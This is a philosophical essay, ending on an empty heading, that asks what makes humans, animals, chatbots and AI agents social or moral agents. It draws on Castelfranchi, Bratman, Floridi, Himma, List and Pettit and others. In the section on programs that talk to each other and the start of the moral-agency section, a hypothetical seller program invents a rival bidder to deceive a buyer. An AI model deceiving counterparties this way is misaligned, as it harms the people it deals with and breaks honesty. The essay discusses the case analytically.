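Jackson and Williams caution that there is no agreed way to give these parts exact values. They don't see this as a weakness, because people can't say exactly how social it is to hug a grandmother either. But the ranking in the table depends on invented numbers, and a different scale for power could reverse the last two rows. The formula helps explain why one act threatens face more than another. To decide whether something is a social agent, one only needs to know whether it can affect face at all.

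Almost anything that communicates can affect someone's face. Jackson and Williams find it hard to think of a meaningful communication that doesn't. Their rare exception is a self-driving car's turn signal, which the car gives because the law requires it, whether or not another driver is there. The face condition therefore excludes very little, so the conditions for agency have to exclude anything else that communicates but isn't a social agent. For example, a library's automatic reminder about an overdue book threatens the borrower's negative face. If the program that sends it never adapts to anything, Jackson and Williams would call it a social actor but not a social agent.

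Critics can object that a system may affect someone's face without understanding anyone. A parrot that has learned the word "idiot" can embarrass a guest in front of his hosts without understanding how the word affects him. The guest has suffered the effect of an insult, but it seems wrong to say the parrot insulted him.

Jackson and Williams reply that a robot's user can't observe its intentions, so a definition that requires intentions would prevent her from classifying it. They admit that their own test also needs some guesswork. For example, judging that a robot responded to a question means assuming that it would have behaved differently without the question. But they consider this a smaller assumption than one about the robot's goals. They add that many developers already call their robots social agents while knowing that the robots represent no goals.

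This is a good defence for someone who studies how people react to robots, because the guest's embarrassment is real whatever the parrot intended. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what the robot itself is doing, since a goal can exist even if it is hard to observe. The definition also requires an addressee, and it is hard to say who that is without mentioning whom the speaker means to reach. Jackson and Williams themselves dismiss the turn signal partly because it has no "specific intended addressee". They could rely instead on outward signs, such as using someone's name or turning towards him, but then the parrot would pass if it happened to be looking at the guest.

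### Goals about other minds

Castelfranchi would count the parrot's remark as a social action only if the bird had a goal and believed the word would serve it. On his account, the actor typically tries to influence what others do by changing their minds.

*Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* distinguishes a weak form of social action, based on beliefs about another's mind, from a strong form, based on goals about another's mind. A pedestrian who sees that a cyclist hasn't noticed her may step back onto the kerb. Her action is social only in the weak sense, because she acts on a belief about what he knows without trying to change what he knows. If she shouts to make him notice her, her action is social in the strong sense. Requests, promises and insults are normally social in the strong sense too.

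The strong form makes cooperation possible through what *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* calls goal delegation and goal adoption. A person delegates a goal when her plan relies on someone else to achieve it, and the other person adopts it when he pursues it because it is hers. Exchange, contracts and organisations are built from these two. *Healing social sciences' psycho-phobia* adds that communication and agreement do not produce cooperation unless the partners also have goals about each other's minds. Two people may agree to carry a piano downstairs and talk the whole way, but they will probably drop it if neither cares whether the other knows that a step is coming.

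The actor's goals needn't be friendly. A poker player who bluffs is acting socially, since he wants his opponent to believe something false.

The main drawback is that the test may exclude toddlers and animals. A two-year-old who raises her arms to her father may want him to understand that she wants to be picked up, or she may just have learned that raising her arms gets her lifted, much as pressing a switch turns on a light. If goals about minds require a concept of belief, many toddlers and probably all dogs fail the test, although they obviously treat people differently from objects.

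A defender of the test can ask for less. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, uses "minimal mindreading", a term Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to describe automatic, non-verbal ways of keeping track of others. A toddler who holds out a toy to the parent who is looking, and not to the one who is asleep, may need nothing more. But minimal mindreading mainly helps to anticipate what somebody will do, and a squirrel that dodges a dog can do that. To count as social in the strong sense, the toddler must also be trying to get the parent's attention or to get the parent to do something. She can want that without a theory of what beliefs are, so the test doesn't have to exclude her.

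### Doing something together

Michael Bratman's account of shared action concerns small groups with nobody in charge. Cila explains it with two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. Each intends that the two of them clean it together, which is more than intending to do his own half. Their reasons may differ, as when John wants a clean room and Bob hopes to find a lost earphone.

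Each also intends that they clean the room through plans that fit together. If John will use only an expensive ecological cleaning product and Bob only the cheap one they already have, their plans conflict, and they can't clean the room together in Bratman's sense until they resolve the conflict. The same condition rules out some kinds of deception. If Bob secretly pours the cheap product into the bucket, he is getting John to help with something John hasn't agreed to. Finally, the flatmates' intentions and their dependence on each other have to be common knowledge between them.

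While they work, Bob watches John's progress with the vacuuming so he knows when to start filling the bucket, and John helps lift the sofa if Bob can't manage it alone. Bratman treats this responsiveness and readiness to help as characteristic of cooperation. If John vacuums in the morning and Bob mops in the evening, with no contact in between, they have only what Bratman calls "prepackaged cooperation".

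Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on what the partners owe each other. She holds that any joint commitment brings obligations and matching entitlements. If Bob leaves to watch television with the floor half mopped, John has lost a helper, but he also has a right to complain, because Bob owed him help with the rest. Gilbert treats this right as part of acting together, whereas Bratman builds shared action out of the intentions of individuals.

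Both accounts describe partners, so something that doesn't meet their conditions may still be a social agent. For example, a heckler who insults a comedian acts towards him without sharing a plan with him.

Bratman's conditions may be too strict even as an account of partnership. Strasser complains that philosophers describe ideal cases that are rare in everyday life, and that their accounts leave out children and animals. For example, a three-year-old who stirs the batter and hands her father the eggs seems to be baking with him, even though she probably has no thoughts about what he knows about her intentions.

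### Junior partners

Strasser answers that the partners in a joint action don't need equal abilities. The father can keep the recipe in mind and correct mistakes, while the child only has to follow along and take her turn. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) explore whether future language models might be "junior participants" in such asymmetric joint actions. They call an exchange "quasi-social" when it is more than tool use but less than full social interaction. In such an exchange, Strasser explains, a person uses her social skills on a machine whose features make this more than a metaphor.

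*From tools to social agents* divides the minimum conditions for a machine partner into conditions of agency and conditions of coordination. For Strasser, coordination involves anticipating what the partner will do next and sharing information. It also involves a "minimal sense of commitment", meaning that one partner expects the other to do their part or feels moved to do their own. Strasser allows only one partner to have this sense, and in the most minimal case only the human does.

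But a gardener can feel committed to her tomatoes, and they still aren't her partners, because they can't anticipate anything she does. A navigation app comes much closer to being a partner. It predicts where the driver is heading, warns her of traffic ahead and changes its directions when she misses a turn. If the app also counts as a minimal agent, it seems to qualify as a junior partner, and some readers will take that as a sign that the conditions are now too weak.

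Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept quasi-sociality for young children and animals but not for machines. Children and animals have emotions, which help them genuinely connect with others, though emotions don't fully make up for missing cognitive abilities. Machines, they argue, have no emotions, so an interactive AI system can act with purpose but cannot enter into social relations. They call such a system a non-social agent.

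This may be right about friendship, but it is less convincing about social agency in general. A swindler who feels nothing for his victims can still flatter them, make them promises and exploit what they believe. He is certainly acting towards them as people with minds. If social agency required emotions, he would be a social agent only to the extent that he had some feeling for somebody. Franda and Sansò need to show that his behaviour depends on emotions he has and a machine lacks, not just on his understanding of people.

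Strasser ends with a scale that runs from tool use through social interaction with machines, with animals and with infants to interaction between adults. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, also defend gradations, which they think avoid some of the confusion over whether people are humanising machines. A single scale is difficult to apply, however, because the ranking depends on what one counts as social. A chatbot can discuss a divorce, which no dog can, but a dog can be pleased to see somebody. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, avoid this difficulty by studying separate dimensions of agency as well as degrees, and they reject any single threshold between agents and non-agents.

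### The dog

A dog that whines by the table passes the face test, because its whining demands somebody's time and food, much as a request does. Its welcome at the front door should count too, since Jackson and Williams say that the expressive robot Kismet would affirm a person's face by making a happy noise when she enters the room. It's less clear whether the dog has a face of its own. It may resent being moved off the sofa, but it probably has no public self-image. The dog passes the test either way, because a social agent only has to affect the face of others.

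On Castelfranchi's test, the dog must want to influence what somebody notices or decides. If it whines just as much in an empty kitchen, it has probably only learned that whining tends to bring food. If it chooses the person who is looking at it, and puts a paw on her knee when whining doesn't work, it is more plausibly trying to get her attention. Such a dog seems to be a social agent in the strong sense, provided that wanting someone's attention doesn't require a concept of attention.

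A dog playing fetch isn't a partner in Bratman's sense, because the game involves no common knowledge of plans. Gilbert's account doesn't fit either, because a dog that loses interest and wanders away hasn't broken an obligation. But on Strasser's account the dog can be a junior partner, and Franda and Sansò wouldn't object.

### Chatbots

Chatbots constantly affect people's face by refusing requests, correcting mistakes, praising drafts and apologising. Under Jackson and Williams's definition, the remaining doubt is whether chatbots are autonomous enough to be agents. A user who thinks a chatbot is can call it a social agent, and one who doesn't should call it a social actor.

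Castelfranchi's test depends on whether anything inside the chatbot amounts to a goal about the user's mind. Jackson and Williams point out that a neural network trained on dialogue may have no explicit representation of goals, beliefs or even the person it is talking to. They fault Castelfranchi's definition for excluding such systems. Castelfranchi could reply that the goals needn't be explicit, since a person explaining something rarely tells herself that she wants to be understood.

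The best evidence would come from how a chatbot handles misunderstandings. Suppose a user has confused weight with mass, and the chatbot works out which of the two she has in mind and corrects that particular mistake. It is using information about what she believes, which is at least close to weak social action. It may also be trying to help her understand, or it may only have learned what sort of text usually follows a confused question. A single conversation isn't enough to tell which, and people who think chatbots have no beliefs will deny even the weak form.

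In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) also argue that a generic language-model agent may answer, plan and converse well yet lack the stable social identity that a social agent needs. A social agent, in their view, must act in relation to roles, norms, expectations and relationships, and these must shape its reasoning as well as its manner. Labelling an agent a "caregiver" isn't enough, because the label doesn't specify what to do when, say, a patient refuses her medicine and asks the agent not to tell her daughter. They therefore propose a detailed persona description, with a stable core for the role, values and longer-lived commitments and a changing part for the current situation and the state of each relationship.

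Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that a persona produces the right behaviour. The proposal is also strict as a definition of social agency. A man who can't form new memories can still thank a nurse or insult a visitor, even if he forgets it five minutes later, but he would struggle to keep a promise. A stable identity thus seems necessary for some social acts but not others, and a chatbot without one may still be able to act socially in some ways.

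Symons and Abumusab argue that some AI systems are social agents because these systems respond to social norms and institutions and can intervene, with some autonomy, in people's relationships and hierarchies. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the online personality Caryn Marjorie, who marketed it as a "virtual girlfriend". It cost a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. Symons and Abumusab worry that such products could damage practices like dating even if every customer consents and is satisfied.

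That concern doesn't depend on what the chatbot wants, so it would still apply if Castelfranchi's test excluded CarynAI. But changing social life isn't enough to make something a social agent, because the telephone changed courtship too and isn't one. On their account, CarynAI differs from a telephone because it responds to norms, for example by answering an affectionate message affectionately. To know whether that response involves any grasp of the other person, we have to return to the question about goals and beliefs.

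### AI agents

Tools and memory can let an AI system keep its promises. A chatbot without them can write that it will remind someone to call the dentist tomorrow but can't send the reminder, whereas an AI agent can put it in a calendar and send it at nine. Gürcan and Challenger suggest storing such commitments outside the language model and giving it the relevant ones whenever it has to make a decision. Long-term coherence would then be a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone.

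Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would say that the AI agent still hasn't promised anything. He argues that in exchanges between people and language models, people do all the judging of what is correct and bear all the accountability. A model's output has practical standing only if people take it up. On his view, undertaking a commitment means holding a position in which others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences. A system could reliably do what it said it would do without holding that position, so making models more capable wouldn't change his conclusion. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

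Fenoglio's argument fits Gilbert's account of joint commitment well. If a shop's AI agent promises a refund and none arrives, the customer will complain to the shop, since she could demand nothing from the program. However, Fenoglio's standard concerns commitments, and many social acts don't involve commitments. A dog, for example, has no accountable position in a human practice either, but it can still beg. His argument gives a reason to doubt that AI agents can promise, but no reason to doubt that they can ask, warn or mislead.

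AI agents do better than chatbots on the face test. An AI agent that has to arrange a meeting may write to six people, ask two of them to move other appointments, and write again to the one who didn't reply. Each message imposes on someone, and the user hasn't chosen each step. But if the messages go out under the user's name, the recipients can't see the agent, just as SnackBot's customers couldn't see its operator, and they will think that the user is pressing them. Someone who knows how the system is built can tell that it chose the wording and the timing.

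Tasks like this also provide better evidence of goals about other minds. Suppose an AI agent is trying to get a refund for a lost parcel, and the clerk believes the parcel arrived. The agent sends the tracking record. When the clerk answers that the record is out of date, the agent finds a newer one. The simplest explanation is that the agent is trying to change what the clerk believes, because it picks each message to remove the particular belief that is blocking the refund. The agent may only want to get the words "refund approved" and see the clerk as an obstacle, but a cynical human customer might see the clerk in the same way, and his letters would still be social acts.

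Shared work is harder to judge. An AI agent that helps someone write a report can adjust its plan when she rewrites a section, avoid editing the paragraph she is working on, and offer to check the figures. This looks much like Bob and John's responsiveness and mutual help. Bratman would also require the agent to intend that the two of them write the report together, and an agent that would just as readily work on the report without her may not have that intention. Even so, it meets Strasser's conditions more clearly than the navigation app does. Cila thinks designers should give such systems the core abilities of cooperation without trying to copy every feature of human partnership.

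Whether an AI agent is a social agent therefore depends on the definition. It qualifies under Jackson and Williams's definition at the user's level of abstraction, and under Castelfranchi's if its states count as beliefs and goals. On Strasser's account it is plausibly a junior partner, but if Fenoglio is right, it is not a party to a joint commitment.

### Programs that talk only to each other

Symons and Abumusab also discuss Duet, a Google assistant for video meetings that could attend in a user's place, deliver her main points and take notes. They ask what would happen if everyone sent one. Suppose five of these assistants meet with no person present, and one tells Maria's assistant that her sales figures are wrong.

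Maria may later read the notes and feel the criticism as keenly as if a colleague had made it, so her face is at stake even though no program's is. Jackson and Williams's definition concerns the face of the addressee. Although the message went to an assistant, it is reasonable to treat Maria as the addressee if the assistant was receiving messages on her behalf, just as we usually think a letter to someone's lawyer is also addressed to the client.

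This solution isn't available when two programs haggle over the price of server space and nobody reads their messages. Jackson and Williams hold that every social action needs a recipient with face, and that whether something has face depends on the level of abstraction. Current robots have none at the developer's level, but at the user's level a robot has face if it responds badly to insults and well to praise. By that reasoning, a program that objects to a rude offer has face for any observer that sees only the messages, including the other program. The two programs could then be acting socially at that level but not at the developer's.

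Castelfranchi's test gives a simpler answer. Suppose the seller's program invents a rival buyer because it predicts that the other program will then raise its bid. If both programs have beliefs and goals, even in List's undemanding sense, the first is bluffing in the same way as the poker player, by trying to give the second a false belief. The poker player's bluff is social because he is trying to influence his opponent's beliefs, and it would still be social if his opponent had no pride. On this point Castelfranchi seems to have a better definition than Jackson and Williams, who claim that any action without an effect on face is "necessarily asocial". Those who think that programs have no beliefs can accept Castelfranchi's definition and still deny that the two programs are social agents.

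Programs can also cooperate without face. Cila reports that Barbara Grosz and her colleagues used Bratman's framework to design software agents that collaborate. A designer can specify that the agents' plans fit together and that each agent helps a partner in difficulty, without mentioning anyone's self-image. It is much less clear that one program can owe another its share of the work, as Gilbert's account would require. Fenoglio holds that nothing the programs send each other counts as a commitment, and that what they send acquires practical standing only when a person uses it. Strasser and Schwitzgebel's notion of a quasi-social partner does not help here, because they devised it for exchanges in which a human is the senior partner.

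## Deciding whether an agent is a moral agent

If a seller's program invents a rival bidder and the buyer overpays as a result, she may call the program dishonest. She is treating it as a moral agent in the wide sense if she means only that it harmed her, and in the strict sense if she means that it should have known better. In the strict sense, she has to explain how a program could know that inventing a bidder was wrong.

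### The wide sense, with numbers

For Floridi, a moral agent is anything that meets his three criteria for agency and can perform a "morally qualifiable" action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. In his supporting example, a hospital security camera shows two entities, H and W, that monitor patients, make flexible decisions and change their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One is a human being and the other is a program, but the video doesn't show which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who can't tell them apart should accept both as moral agents. This doesn't follow, because a camera may also fail to distinguish a real banknote from a forgery, and that doesn't make the forgery money. Still, Floridi can fairly ask his critics to say what difference between H and W the camera misses.

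Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to tell good agents from evil ones. To apply it, an observer needs a formula, the *threshold function*, that turns the observed quantities into a single number. People also have to agree in advance on a *tolerance*, the highest number they will accept.

Suppose a program controls a patient's insulin pump and learns from how her body responds. Her doctors want her blood glucose to be 7 millimoles per litre and accept a deviation of up to 3 in either direction. If g is the reading, the threshold function is

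f(g) = |g − 7|

and the tolerance is 3. These are four invented readings from one day:

| Time | Reading (g) | f(g) | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 6.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 12:00 | 9.2 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 16:00 | 4.4 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 20:00 | 3.1 | 3.9 | No |

The last reading makes the program evil, since one violation is enough. That seems harsh if the patient told the program she was about to eat and then skipped dinner, but an observer who considers only glucose can't know that she did.

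Floridi suggests a more forgiving standard for an email filter that keeps learning. It may misfile up to a fixed percentage of messages. The doctors could likewise allow 5 per cent of readings to fall outside the tolerance. If the pump takes 288 readings a day, one every five minutes, and 12 fall outside, the rate is 4.2 per cent and the program is good. The same readings could make it evil under a stricter standard.

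Floridi accepts that people set the tolerance using their own ethical judgement. But this means the doctors have already answered the difficult moral question of how much danger to accept for a treatment that works most of the time, and the program only has to stay within the limit they set.

### Moral agency without responsibility

Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. He calls an agent *accountable* for any good or evil it is the source of, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. Most other writers use "accountable" differently, for something that has to answer for what it did.

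Floridi separates identifying the source of a harm from assigning blame because the first is useful even when nobody is to blame. Teams write software, often from ready-made components, and programs from different makers can interact in ways that none of them foresaw. There may then be no programmer to blame, but people can still modify the program, disconnect it or delete it. Floridi thinks it is a "juridical fallacy" to reduce all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility. For example, parents correct children who are too young to be responsible, and search-and-rescue dogs save lives although the search is only a game to them.

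Critics object that a program without responsibility is only machinery that does harm or good. Floridi himself compares re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, and nobody calls a river a moral agent. He could answer that a program, unlike a river, adapts, so it may find another route to the same harmful result after an engineer blocks the first. That is a good reason to call the program a dangerous agent, but it doesn't explain why we need the word "moral".

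Floridi's other examples don't fully supply the reason either. Parents correct a child partly so that she will become responsible, but nobody corrects an insulin pump for that purpose. Floridi also cites Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, as a moral agent without responsibility. But Oedipus could recognise moral reasons and answer for his acts in general. He lacked responsibility for these acts, so he is a strict moral agent with an excuse.

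Brey's term "moral factor" would therefore serve the same purpose with less risk of confusion. Anyone who wants to blame an agent needs the strict sense of "moral agent".

### Understanding, control and answering for an act

To be a moral agent in the strict sense, an agent must understand moral reasons, control its acts, and be fit to be held accountable for them. Himma divides understanding moral reasons into four abilities. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it, recognize which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. For instance, a person who sees someone aim a loaded gun at a stranger must be able to recognize that the rule against killing applies. Since Himma requires correct answers only in clear cases, two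 people can disagree about euthanasia and both be moral agents.

Himma says an agent has control only if it directly causes its own behaviour. If somebody secretly injects a man with a drug that fills him with irresistible rage, he doesn't freely choose to hit the person next to him. The blow still comes from his own body and his own anger, so it isn't enough for the behaviour to start inside the agent. "Directly cause" must also exclude impulses that the agent had no chance of resisting.

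Being fit to be held to account is harder to define. Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, treat moral agency as a capacity to take responsibility as well as to be held responsible. They discuss a "Moral Turing Test" that Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000, in which something counts as a moral agent if it makes the right decision often enough. A high score alone wouldn't show that a system could take responsibility. The insulin program, for example, could score well and still be unable to answer to a patient for a failure.

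Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that anything that takes part in a system of rewards and punishments must be responsive to penalties. Officials respond to penalties because they can suffer and because they value their time and rank. This is a sensible requirement for a government office, which has to discipline its staff, but it is too strong as a condition of moral agency. Penalties may no longer matter to a dying man who has betrayed a friend, but the friend can still fairly demand an explanation. The man only has to be able to understand the demand and either defend what he did or admit that it was wrong.

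Himma treats understanding and control as jointly sufficient for moral agency, and an ordinary adult who has both can also answer for an act. Companies and machines are harder to judge because they may seem to have understanding and control even when it's unclear whether there is anyone to answer for what they do.

### Companies

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed their test of responsibility with organised groups in mind. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

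- *Normative significance*: the agent faces a choice in which it may do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- *Judgmental capacity*: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
- *Relevant control*: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

Suppose a drug company learns that one of its painkillers may cause heart attacks. It faces a morally significant choice between withdrawing the drug and continuing to sell it. It has judgmental capacity because its safety staff collect reports, its doctors assess them, and its board decides what the company ought to do. It also has control, because staff stop production and recall the drug if the board orders it. A shell company with only a postal address and a bank account would lack at least judgmental capacity.

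List and Pettit argue that a group's judgement can differ from those of its members. This answers an objection that could be made here, that only the directors are making judgements. For example, a board of three might have to apply a company policy of withdrawing a drug if the risk is serious and a warning label would not be enough.

| Director | Is the risk serious? | Is a label too weak? | Withdraw the drug? |
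|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each of the two reasons and accepts the conclusion that follows, the company withdraws the drug, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Explaining why the company acted therefore requires looking at its procedure as well as what each director believed.

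The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that only a company's members have intentions. The company has no mind to form them, so talk of what "the company intended" is figurative. He also worries that blaming the company shifts attention away from the people who acted and lets the punishment fall on employees who did nothing wrong.

Velasquez could say that all three directors intended to follow the voting rule, and that this intention and their votes fully explain the withdrawal. He would be right that no extra mind is at work, but List and Pettit don't need one. On List's definition, anything that plays the part of a belief or a goal counts as a belief or a goal, even if it consists of votes and rules. The disagreement is over whether intentions have to belong to a single conscious mind. A well-organised company meets List and Pettit's conditions for moral agency but not Velasquez's. His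 worry about punishment is a reason to hold the directors responsible as well as the company, which List and Pettit's account allows.

### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

Himma thinks an agent must be conscious to have either of his two capacities, though he doesn't mention consciousness in defining them. He also argues that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel something like pride or shame. It would be pointless to reproach a scheduling program for double-booking a room, however complicated its calculations were.

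A defender of company responsibility can reply that when we blame a wrongdoer we also demand an explanation, an apology and a change of conduct, and that a company can provide these without feeling shame. Himma could answer that this is only regulation, since a fine is just a cost to a company that can't feel bad about it. The dispute then depends on whether blame implies that the wrongdoer deserves to feel guilty. If it does, only a conscious agent can be blamed. If blame is mainly a demand for acknowledgement and reform, the case for requiring consciousness is weaker.

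Carissa Véliz defends the requirement differently, by comparing algorithms to "moral zombies", which would behave as we do without experiencing anything. She argues that a being that has never felt pleasure or pain can't understand what it does to others when it hurts them, and so can't act on the reasons that matter. Her argument allows for people born unable to feel physical pain, who know that they shouldn't burn anyone. They have been frightened, lonely and disappointed, so they have some idea of what suffering is. But some moral reasons don't seem to depend on suffering. Someone could see that it is unfair to pay two equally good workers differently without imagining how either of them feels.

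Deborah Johnson requires a moral agent to have its own intentions to act. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* that Johnson grants computer systems a kind of intentionality, because designers build their own aims into them and users add theirs. But she thinks those people wholly determine it, so computers can be "moral entities" but never moral agents. A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same function, yet the officer can see an ambulance coming and decide that it matters more than the queue. Johnson and Keith Miller add that a program can be built only to get results. A trading program can make money without modelling how a human trader thinks, and a program could likewise produce acceptable moral verdicts without taking account of what makes them right.

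The weakest part of Johnson's argument is the claim that designers and users wholly determine what a system aims at. The claim fits a traffic light, but designers of learning systems often can't predict what their systems will do. Parents and teachers also shape a child's aims, yet the intentions she has as an adult are still her own. Johnson would answer that human beings, unlike machines, freely choose how to act. Tollon objects that this makes the definition of a moral agent depend on free will, so we couldn't classify machines until philosophers had settled whether people are free.

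Functional accounts consider what a system's states do and leave aside what they feel like. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system can have an ethics of its own if it derives principles, pursues goals by norms and can revise those norms at a higher level. It draws on Bratman's analysis of intentions as parts of plans that organise action and guide deliberation, because that analysis does not mention experience. A system with these capacities would do more than match the moral answers in its training data, because it could detect a conflict between two of its principles and change one. But the paper leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires consciousness, so someone could accept all of it and still agree with Himma that moral agency does.

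Behaviourists such as John Danaher go further, arguing that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that have moral status, we should grant it moral status too. Danaher is mainly concerned with moral patients, but one can make the same argument about moral agents. We hold colleagues responsible without directly observing their consciousness, and a system that gives reasons, keeps its word and admits its mistakes over many years would have passed every test we apply to each other.

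We have more evidence about our colleagues than their behaviour. They have brains like ours and a similar history, so the best explanation of their apologies is the same as for our own. An AI system trained on millions of human apologies might instead be imitating them. Long experience of a system could still be evidence of moral agency, especially if it behaves well in situations unlike its training, but the same behaviour is weaker evidence than it would be from a colleague.

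### Choosing which practices to include a system in

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think the dispute about consciousness has become unproductive. They propose asking how far, and in what ways, we should include artificial systems in the practices that normally presuppose moral agents. The answer can differ from one practice to another. A hospital might reasonably require a program that ranks emergency patients to give reasons for each ranking, and might let a doctor challenge them. It could do this without giving the program a vote on the ethics committee or expecting anyone to resent or forgive it.

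Schmitz and Bryson give advice that a public office could follow without a theory of consciousness. They recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure staff can check whether an AI system is working correctly. They argue that an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between officials and machines, comes from bad design and can be avoided when offices use AI.

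But the older question still matters in some cases. If blame is partly meant to make someone understand what they have done, then whether to include a system in blaming depends on whether it can understand what it has done. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is more useful for practices whose purpose doesn't depend on the system's inner life, such as catching errors, than for practices meant to bring about understanding.

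### Toddlers and dogs

A toddler meets the strict conditions only in part. She may know that hitting her brother is "naughty" before she can say why or see that hiding his favourite toy is unkind in much the same way. Her self-control is also patchy, since she may cry with regret while doing what she was told not to do. Her parents scold her to teach her, and they don't think she deserves what an adult would for the same act. Her moral agency grows gradually, and there may be no particular day when she acquires it.

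Himma thinks dogs can't deliberate on reasons at all. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar division. For Dennett, a moral agent has to be an *intentional system*, something whose behaviour we can usefully explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Spiegel notes that infants and complex animals are intentional agents in this sense but are not usually considered moral agents.

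Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?*, argues that moral reasons can move an animal to act even if it isn't responsible for what it does. He calls such an animal a *moral subject*. For example, a dog that goes to a crying child and stays with her may be acting out of concern, and her distress is a good moral reason for going. A moral agent, as he uses the term, is also responsible for what it does. A moral subject is still more than a moral patient, which only has to be something that others can wrong.

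One objection is that the dog may only find crying unpleasant and want it to stop. Observation can partly settle this. A dog that leaves the room when the door is open was probably trying to relieve its own discomfort, while one that stays with the child despite the open door is more plausibly responding to her.

A more philosophical objection is that a motive isn't moral unless the agent can step back and judge whether it is a good one. On this view, a dog that can't do this has no more control over its kindness than the drugged man has over his rage. Rowlands answers that stepping back doesn't by itself give anybody control, since our judgements about our motives have causes too. People who rush to help a fallen stranger rarely examine their motives first, and we don't think less of them for it.

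If Rowlands is right, a dog partly meets the first strict condition, because it can act for moral reasons even though it can't state or question them. It still isn't a moral agent in the strict sense, since nobody can ask it to justify itself. Rowlands's category of moral subject also differs from Floridi's wide sense of moral agent. A rescue dog that is only playing a game does good, so Floridi counts it as a moral agent. For Rowlands, the dog acts as a moral subject only if some concern for the missing person motivates it.

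### Language models

A language model is almost the reverse of Rowlands's dog. It can state moral principles, pick out the relevant facts and apply the principles to clear cases, but there is little reason to think that it acts out of concern for anyone. It seems, at least in text, to have all four abilities that make up moral understanding in Himma's account.

But an agent may say the right thing without understanding it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes people's judgements of a model's answers from moral understanding in the model itself. It concludes that current models lack moral competence if this requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It also points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. For example, a model asked for a strict Kantian's view of white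 lies, and then for a utilitarian's, may argue both equally fluently. A good ethics teacher can do this too, but students who ask for her own view can expect roughly the same answer a week later.

Dai applies List and Pettit's conditions to language models. One can argue that a model faces a significant choice each time it could write either of two texts, and that it has some capacity to judge which is better. She thinks relevant control is the difficult condition to meet for many kinds of harm, because a system may represent a moral judgement without being able to act on it. For example, if a landlord asks a chatbot to compare two applicants for a flat, the chatbot can warn him about discrimination, but he decides who gets the flat.

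This limitation is less severe for an AI agent. An agent that handles the landlord's correspondence and can decline to send a discriminatory rejection has control over that message in List and Pettit's sense. Its developers and the landlord set most of the limits it works within, but employees also work within limits that others set. Whether the agent meets List and Pettit's conditions therefore depends mainly on whether it understands why the rejection is wrong.

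Accountability is harder to establish for both chatbots and AI agents. A chatbot will apologise when a user complains, but it may have no record of the complaint in the next conversation, and changing its parameters is closer to what Floridi calls re-engineering than to punishment. An AI agent with memory can record what it did, explain it later and act differently. These abilities are part of what accountability requires, but they don't show that the agent regards the act as its own.

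### Keshet's argument about sampling

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no improvement of this kind would make current language models responsible. He reasons as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning thoughts that are about things for the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
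3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature isn't mistaken about anything, because its display is about temperature only for the people who read it. He thinks a language model's words get their meaning from people in the same way.

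The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose somebody asks whether to confess a mistake to a friend, and to keep things simple the model can only answer "Yes", with probability 0.7, or "No", with probability 0.3. A setting called *temperature*, written T, changes the odds:

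new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

With T at 1, the odds stay at 70 to 30. With T at 0.5, each probability is squared, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and then divided by the total, giving about 84 per cent and 16 per cent. If the operator sets the program to always pick the most likely token, it answers "Yes" every time.

Keshet is surely right that the random pick isn't a choice. A person who lets a die decide whether to confess has avoided choosing. The temperature example also shows that randomness matters little here, since an operator can remove it completely without giving the model any more or less authorship. If the model makes anything like a choice, it must do so in the calculation that made "Yes" more likely than "No". The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, and thus on what happens before the sampling.

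Keshet supports this step partly by describing how models learn. He says that developers train them to predict the next token in human text and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the initial stage, but developers commonly follow it with reinforcement learning on answers the model generates, so it isn't quite accurate to describe these models only as imitators of text. This doesn't refute him, since a model can learn to produce approved answers without endorsing any of them.

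#### The functionalist reply

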